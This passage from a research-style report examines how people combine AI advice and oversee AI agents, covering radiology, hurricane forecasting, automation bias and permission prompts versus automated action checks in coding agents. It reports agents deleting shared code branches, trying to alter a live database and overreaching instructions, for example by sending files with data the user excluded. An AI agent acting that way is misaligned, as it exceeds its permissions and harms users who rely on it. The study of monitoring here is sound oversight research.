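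More information shouldn't make a careful reader worse on average, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists were combining the two opinions. The model that fitted best was:

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (log-odds without AI)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the condition is present. The AI's evidence is how much its prediction raises or lowers the log-odds from those for a typical patient. A radiologist who used the information perfectly would give both terms a weight of 1, provided the AI's evidence counted only what the radiologist didn't already know.

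The radiologists underweighted the AI's evidence, giving it less than a third of the weight they gave their own. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its assessment was based on the same X-ray as theirs.

For example, suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%. The AI detects the same shadow and puts it at 30%. The AI's lower figure should, if anything, make her less worried. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so if she forgets that the shadow has already influenced her own estimate, she takes the AI's figure as further evidence of disease. With the weights above, she moves from 40% to 50%. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of mistake. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

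Radiologists would therefore not have solved the problem by trusting the AI more, because they would also have counted the shared evidence more heavily. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. Very few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, which is how hospitals normally use these tools. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own information correctly, AI assistance would be the best option for many more patients.

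The experiment used an academic image classifier from 2019 that listed probabilities without giving reasons. A current model could explain what it saw, which might help the radiologist notice that both were describing the same shadow. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. That gain was measured against people working alone, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

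### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center face a similar problem, but their forecasts can soon be checked against what the storm did. Every six hours, after studying many computer models, they issue an official forecast of a storm's path and strength. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that they began to use AI models in June 2025. In 2026 they added one from Google DeepMind to some of the blends of models they rely on. Comparing the official forecast with DeepMind's own therefore compares people working with AI to the AI alone.

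In 2026, DeepMind's AI model alone predicted storm paths better than the official forecast did. Up to September 6, it beat the official forecast in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined, by as much as 30% at five days ahead. The two were about level on storm strength. These figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, and appear in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the Florida station's hurricane specialist Michael Lowry. The model also came first for storm paths in 2025, with the official forecast second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

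In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett maintains that the centre's official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any individual model, but he gives no figures. His claim was probably true for years before DeepMind's model arrived, but the 2025 ranking and Franklin's 2026 figures both contradict it for storm paths.

The centre may still have good reason not to publish the model's output unchanged. Lowry explains that forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for consistency. A model's forecast can swing back and forth with each new run, and officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted track jumped about while the official one moved steadily east. Franklin thought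 the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

Average track error doesn't measure this steadiness. Franklin's figures also don't separate the accuracy that forecasters gave up deliberately from any they lost by misjudging the models. Such misjudgment would be understandable in 2025, when the model was experimental and nobody knew it would be the most accurate, but it is harder to excuse after two seasons.

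Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, gives another reason for keeping specialists. He told AFP, the news agency behind the eNCA report, that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to determine a storm's current structure. If this information improves the forecast, it should help most in the first hours, when the storm's present state matters most. DeepMind's lead was largest later, at four and five days.

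### When the pair beats both

A pair can do better than both its members only if each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. In the earlier example, the hospital statistician alone would get 70 of 100 analyses right, and the agent alone would get 85. If their errors are unrelated, they are both right on about 60 analyses and both wrong on 4 or 5. Only the agent is right on about 25, and only the statistician on 10 or 11. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get over 95 right. But if the agent's 15 errors are all among the statistician's 30, that person would get only 85 right, the same as the agent alone.

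She also has to know when to trust her own answer over the agent's. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 36 analyses, and the agent is right in 71% of these. If she picks the right answer less often than that, she would do better to accept the agent's answer every time. The joint score of 80 in the example means that she picked the right answer in only 57% of the disagreements. Her knowledge could have added up to ten points to the agent's score, but her choices lowered it by five.

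A person and an AI most reliably make different errors when one has information the other lacks. The clinical histories helped the radiologists because the AI had never seen them, and the statistician's memory of the 2023 recording change is useful for the same reason. A person adds less by rechecking what the AI has already examined. The person's advantage can shrink if the AI gets the same information. A hospital could, for example, give newer AI the clinical histories.

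People can get better at deciding whether to trust their own judgement or the AI's. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the radiology experiment using all fifteen findings for which the AI made predictions. Accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. Calibration one standard deviation better went with an extra gain of half a percentage point, about as much as the average gain. This is a correlation, and when the three groups of radiologists were analysed separately, it was statistically significant in only one.

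Feedback may build this kind of self-knowledge. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis and identified two promising aids: telling people afterwards whether they were right, and having the AI explain its answers. Hurricane forecasters get feedback within days, but the statistician may never learn whether a table she approved was wrong.

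It may also help to ask people for their opinion before they see the AI's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) includes this among the things a human-AI team should settle in advance, along with who is demonstrably better at each task and who has information the other lacks. An independent first opinion shows where the person and the AI disagree, but it doesn't ensure that the person then weighs the two opinions correctly. In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists gave their own estimates first, without any clear benefit.

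A formula can weigh the person's estimate against the AI's instead. In the radiology experiment, the score of 0.88 came from a formula that combined each radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's. The most accurate forecasts of hurricane strength in 2026 came from a program that blends the best models and corrects their known biases, ahead of both DeepMind's model and the official forecast. With a formula, the person contributes information, and nobody has to decide on the spot which estimate to trust. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may start to exaggerate their estimates if they know that a formula will adjust them.

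Dividing the work avoids the choice. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was +0.22, too uncertain to rule out chance. The 2026 analysis found better results relative to the stronger party when the two divided the work, but it did not test whether the division was the cause. At the hospital, the statistician could add a sentence about the 2023 change to the agent's instructions and let an automatic test check the merged tables. The agent would then have her information before it started, and she would have fewer chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

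## Why do people miss an AI's mistakes?

To correct an AI's error, a reviewer has to look for it, recognise it, and trust her own judgement over the AI's. Automation bias can stop her at any of these steps and lead to two kinds of error. She makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, as the hospital statistician would if she approved the table with the double counting because the agent reported that the merge had worked. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, if the agent lists three problems with the records but leaves out the double counting, the statistician may deal with those three and look no further.

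Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right. A statistician's complacency may do no harm for months because the agent happens to make no serious mistakes. A statistician who isn't complacent can still make an error of commission if she checks the table, notices that the totals look odd and accepts them because she assumes the agent must be right.

### From the control room to the cockpit

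In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people the part of the work they do worst. Engineers automate a plant or an aircraft because they consider people unreliable, then expect the same people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that hardly ever changes, and Bainbridge cited evidence that their attention fades after about half an hour. When they do have to take over, the situation is unusual and they are out of practice. She also noted that if a computer is given a job because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge those decisions.

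Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested how a computer aid affects people's vigilance. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

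Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen.

Even so, the aid helped overall. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, gives average scores of about 89 out of 100 with the aid and 84 without it. But the aid alone was right on 88 events, so the students improved on it by less than one event on average. They corrected 47% of its failures but made errors on just under 6% of the events it had handled correctly, which nearly cancelled out the gain.

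The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. So people can know that a system makes mistakes, and even overestimate how many, without checking it enough to find them.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to act on. In a related simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. A reviewer's honest statement that she checked something is therefore weak evidence that she did.

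In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice or instructions alone did not remove them. They attributed both largely to attention, because people monitor automation least when other tasks compete for their attention.

### What makes the errors hard to see

An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) shows how attention drifts. People performed flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed the failures easily. A statistician who skims an AI agent's analysis between meetings is therefore working in conditions that make mistakes easy to miss, especially if the agent has been right all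 week.

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in images resembling luggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers may likewise catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as it improves and makes fewer of them.

Errors in fluent output are also hard to recognise. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge short automatic checks that a large language model (LLM) had written for simple functions. One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The faulty check for it looked sensible but failed whenever an item appeared twice in the first list. Across all functions, the programmers judged 74% of the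 correct checks accurately but only 49% of the faulty ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

Half of the checks in this experiment were faulty. By the earlier formula for overrides, if fewer than about 35% were faulty, accepting all of them would give more correct verdicts than relying on these programmers. The checks came from older models, and a programmer who could run the code would probably do better.

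An AI's comments can also draw attention to the wrong place. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of an LLM's review. They found more minor problems, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save any time.

Checking can take nearly as long as doing the work. Suppose it takes the statistician half an hour to check an analysis, the agent is wrong in 2% of cases, and she would catch half of those errors. On average, 100 checks take 50 hours and catch one error. If she considers only her own time, checking is worthwhile only when a missed error would take up more than 50 hours of it. She may therefore reasonably skip the check even when that is bad for the patients, who would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI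 in medical education, reports that people defer to automated advice more as it becomes harder to verify.

Finally, people make less effort when responsibility feels shared. In the flight simulator, students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up study with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made as many errors as people flying alone, even though both members knew they were responsible for monitoring. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, so divided attention may explain part of this result. Requiring a second signature on the hospital's analyses could fail because of both shared responsibility and divided attention.

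### Did expertise or training protect professionals?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that tested whether experience protects radiologists from missing an AI's mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

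| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The comparison exaggerates the harm, because some of the gap comes from right suggestions improving the ratings. Measuring the harm alone would require comparing wrong suggestions with no suggestion.

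Training in using AI did not prevent errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

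Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

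The errors in that trial were deliberate, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a model's own mistakes in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered exam-style questions, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

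When doctors were right and the LLM was wrong, they were much more likely to abandon their answer if they thought one of the LLM's sources supported it. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the LLM's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the sources may have looked most convincing on questions where the doctors were already unsure. But careful reviewers look for citations, so this problem is harder to solve than laziness because it can mislead them too.

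### Rejecting good advice

Warnings about automation bias can make people forget that users also reject correct AI answers. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the LLM alone would have been right in about 87.5% of the decisions, more often than the doctors who could consult it. In 171 decisions, the doctor was wrong at first and the LLM was right, and the doctor rejected the LLM's answer in 61 of them. Doctors gave up a right answer for the LLM's wrong one only 17 times. Under-reliance therefore caused more errors than over-reliance, although a count of exam answers doesn't measure which errors would have hurt patients more.

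Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than people. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

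Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse, which they called algorithm appreciation. They asked people to make an estimate, see some advice and revise it. A common measure of how far people move is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the statistician expects 12% of patients to be readmitted, the agent predicts 18%, and she settles on 14%, her weight of advice is one third. In the experiments, people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals gave it less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

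The two results are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and most of Logg and colleagues' had not. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that people tended to rely heavily on conversational AI at first, and less after they had evidence that it was wrong. Experts have another reason to resist algorithms, since they are used to being right. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies on the topic find algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

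Under-reliance also occurs in everyday care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, where an LLM read clinical officers' notes and showed a red alert when it detected a serious problem. Clinical officers train for three years and do much of the work of doctors. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were not clinically justified.

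Treatment failed in about 2% of patients whether or not the officers had the LLM, with no significant difference. This may be partly because the officers relied on the LLM too little, but with so few failures, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

A remedy that only makes people more suspicious would have made the dermatologists and the clinical officers perform worse, so a fair test has to count both the wrong AI answers people accept and the correct ones they reject.

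### Explanations and confidence displays

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies into those that help people understand the AI and those that make them weigh the evidence for themselves. Explanations belong to the first group. The case for them seems obvious, since faulty reasoning should alert people to a wrong answer.

Showing people explanations or confidence figures alongside an AI's advice has not clearly improved their accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 comparisons of AI advice with and without these additions. They raised accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so they may help somewhat, do nothing or do slight harm. Most of the systems were simple classifiers,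 so the result may not apply to LLMs, which can give much fuller reasons.

Step-by-step explanations helped radiologists most in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI, compared with 5 points for a bare answer and 2.5 points for a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. The two smaller gains were not statistically significant.

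Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the AI's errors, but their own figures give little support for this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time when it showed its reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when it gave only an answer. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, so the gain may come from better answers and radiologists' greater willingness to accept them. The ranked list was clearly harmful when its first diagnosis was wrong, since radiologists chose that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time.

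Poor explanations also do harm. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, comments on the automatic checks did not help programmers overall. They judged the checks less accurately with poor comments than with good ones, and were more confident with poor comments than with none.

A confidence display takes almost no time to read, but it is useful only if the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing a model's confidence helped people rely on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. But their decisions did not become more accurate, partly because the cases that were hard for the model were often hard for them too.

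### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. In an experiment with 199 people, some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its answer, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with simple explanations, but did not eliminate it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Participants disliked the designs that worked best.

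Making people judge first can also lead them to rely too little on the AI. In a test with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who first had to record a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen compared having the AI give its opinion first with having the clinician do so, using 70 clinicians. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, against 75% with the usual resources, so clinicians gained no visible advantage from going first. This may be partly because the AI's opinion was not independent once it had seen the clinician's. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, all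 three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output in 48% of sampled cases when the AI went second, but in only 3% when it went first, although the developers had told it to reason independently.

To make a full judgement first, the statistician would have to do the analysis herself, which would also defeat the purpose of the hospital's agent. It would be quicker for her to write down, before opening the results, how many patients there should be and roughly what effect she expects. If she expects 4,000 patients and the table has 4,600, she has a reason to look for the double counting.

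### Accountability and practice at finding errors

Telling people they are responsible has done little by itself. Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu tested several ways of assigning responsibility for diagnoses. The 96 doctors in the study diagnosed written cases with advice from GPT-5.2. Doctors given full responsibility were right in 59.6% of cases, almost the same as the 59.2% in a group given no special instructions. Doctors who shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right in only 49.6%, though the difference could be due to chance. Doctors who were reminded of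 their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI did best, at 71.7%.

Such a reminder takes little time, but the study had only 24 doctors in each group, and people may start to ignore reminders after the first few hundred. The reminder also can't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, because then they agree. It's also unclear whether the reminder reduced over-reliance. Doctors who received it changed their answers more often than the group without instructions, so it may have worked by making them accept more good advice.

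Practice with real failures looks more promising than instruction. In Skitka's follow-up study, neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. Teaching them about automation bias reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but not errors of omission. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants experience an automated aid's failures while training for a simulated control room. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely.

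Feedback on each answer had the largest effect. Jones and colleagues had students discuss difficult reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. The feedback taught students which assistant to trust, but not how to recognise a false argument. After several correct answers, the good assistant could also persuade them of a wrong one.

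Most reviewers get no such feedback, but planted errors can supply it. Airport security inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags, then tells screeners whether they noticed them. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. However, false alarms also increase, because people become more willing to report a target.

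Suppose the statistician at the hospital reviews 200 analyses a month, and two contain a serious error. If a colleague adds eight analyses with known errors, she has 4% more to read, but the share with errors rises from 1% to almost 5%. She also learns how many of the eight she caught. Over a year, about a hundred planted errors would give the hospital a reasonable estimate of the share she corrects. The colleague has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the results, and the planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. If they are all obvious, like a negative number of patients, she could catch every one and still miss the double counting.

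## Does approving an agent's actions one by one catch the dangerous ones?

The hospital statistician can later correct a mistake she missed in a finished table, but if an agent deletes the raw records, the damage is done before anyone reads its report. Coding agents therefore came with permission prompts, which are requests to approve a single action before the agent carries it out.

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs approval to run a command, it shows the user the exact command and a short description, such as "Run the test suite", and waits for an answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands, or refuse and tell the agent why. Most commands that only read files run without a prompt, and users can write their own rules about what to allow or refuse.

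Until August 2026, Claude Code started in this mode unless the user changed it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls the old default "purposefully conservative" because it asked about every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Anthropic had reason to be cautious. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a log of the company's own incidents, in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and tried to alter a live database. But the frequent prompts kept users from starting a long task and walking away. They can also cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they have to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless.

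### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of whether people still notice a dangerous action. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

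Anthropic put the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands and blocks those it judges too risky. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
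| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were a poor backup because they caught only about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless the vendor placed the dangerous command at random, some of the decline could come from fast, careless testers reaching 50 prompts more often. Still, the decline fits the older findings on monitoring reliable systems and searching for rare targets.

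### When people catch more

The 13.6% figure is probably too low for developers working on their own projects. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, which is more useful if people can leave it running. Two experiments from outside the company found much higher rates.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond its instructions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond instructions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary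 ones.

In the other experiment, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

In both experiments, approving requests was the participants' whole task, and many of the requests deserved refusal. Yan's prompts also described each action in everyday language. A developer, by contrast, reviews technical commands while trying to get something else done, and may go weeks without seeing a dangerous one. The studies used different people and different dangers, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these causes. But it suggests that people's low rate in Anthropic's experiment comes largely from the conditions in which they approve actions, rather than from an inability to recognise danger.

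Whether a person catches a dangerous action depends partly on what the approval prompt shows. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's instruction. The hospital's statistician could make the same mistake by approving an agent's request to email a "results" file that also contains patients' names.

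Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts, with 20 people using each:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
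| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes.

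Uninformative prompts also cause problems outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

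Showing people fewer prompts did not make them stricter in Yan's experiment. One group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to decide on most actions as they came up. They saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. The comparison is imperfect because people who had chosen "never" for some kinds of action didn't see prompts for those actions.

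For a third group, an AI model let eight of the necessary actions through and referred the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions. An automated check that leaves the final decision to a person can't block an action that the person approves. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, though, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, and a traveller may be glad to have $12 of insurance that she didn't ask for.

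### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. It sees the later figure as a sign that many people click without reading. But if nearly all requests are harmless, a careful person would also approve nearly all of them.

OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves an even larger share of requests, about 99%, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In a test with synthetic cases of overreach, it refused 90.3%. A reviewer with a high approval rate can therefore still be checking carefully, and only a test with known dangerous actions can show whether it is. Anthropic's experiment was such a test, and its result for long sessions is more worrying. Testers who had answered 50 prompts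 refused the dangerous command about 5% of the time, hardly more than the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse.

People treat plans differently from individual actions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task. A plan describes in ordinary language what the user will get, and the user is the best judge of whether she wants it. The statistician would see at once that a plan to count scheduled second operations as readmissions was wrong for her study, but she might miss the same mistake in a command that filters the records.

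Many of the rejections behind the 39% may only be requests for a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans. Approving a plan also doesn't control the commands that follow. In the invoice example, the plan could have been acceptable. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

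In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. About 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention if the prompt makes the danger visible. One developer complained in an interview that approving everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

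Many people turn off some or all of the approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes. Requiring approval for every action can therefore protect users less than a less demanding rule that they leave on.

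Reviewing requests also takes a lot of time for each dangerous one stopped. Suppose that two in every thousand requests are dangerous, that each decision takes 16 seconds, as with the short prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and that people catch 13.6% of the dangerous requests. They would spend about 16 hours reviewing requests for each dangerous one they stopped. Developers probably click faster, but the agent also has to wait whenever they are away from the screen.

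Automated checks remove most stops for human approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have needed a person's approval under the manual setting. The automated reviewer refused seven of them, and the agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, so a person had to step in three times. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Business customers who use auto mode also submit about 25% more pull requests, but the teams that adopted it may already have been more productive, and extra pull requests don't always become finished work.

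### Does the automated check prevent more harm in real use?

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged for review by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

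These percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automated ones, and 20 of each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones would contain serious harm, even though the two modes were equally safe. The systems could flag more automated sessions if, for example, they flagged many in which the automated check had already blocked something.

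Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. Some of the harmful commands in manual sessions may never have produced a prompt, because a user's "don't ask again" rules still apply there, while auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. Even if the difference in harm is real, it may come partly from commands that users were never asked to approve. The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode is much more dangerous in ordinary use, but it can't establish that auto mode prevents more than half of the harm.

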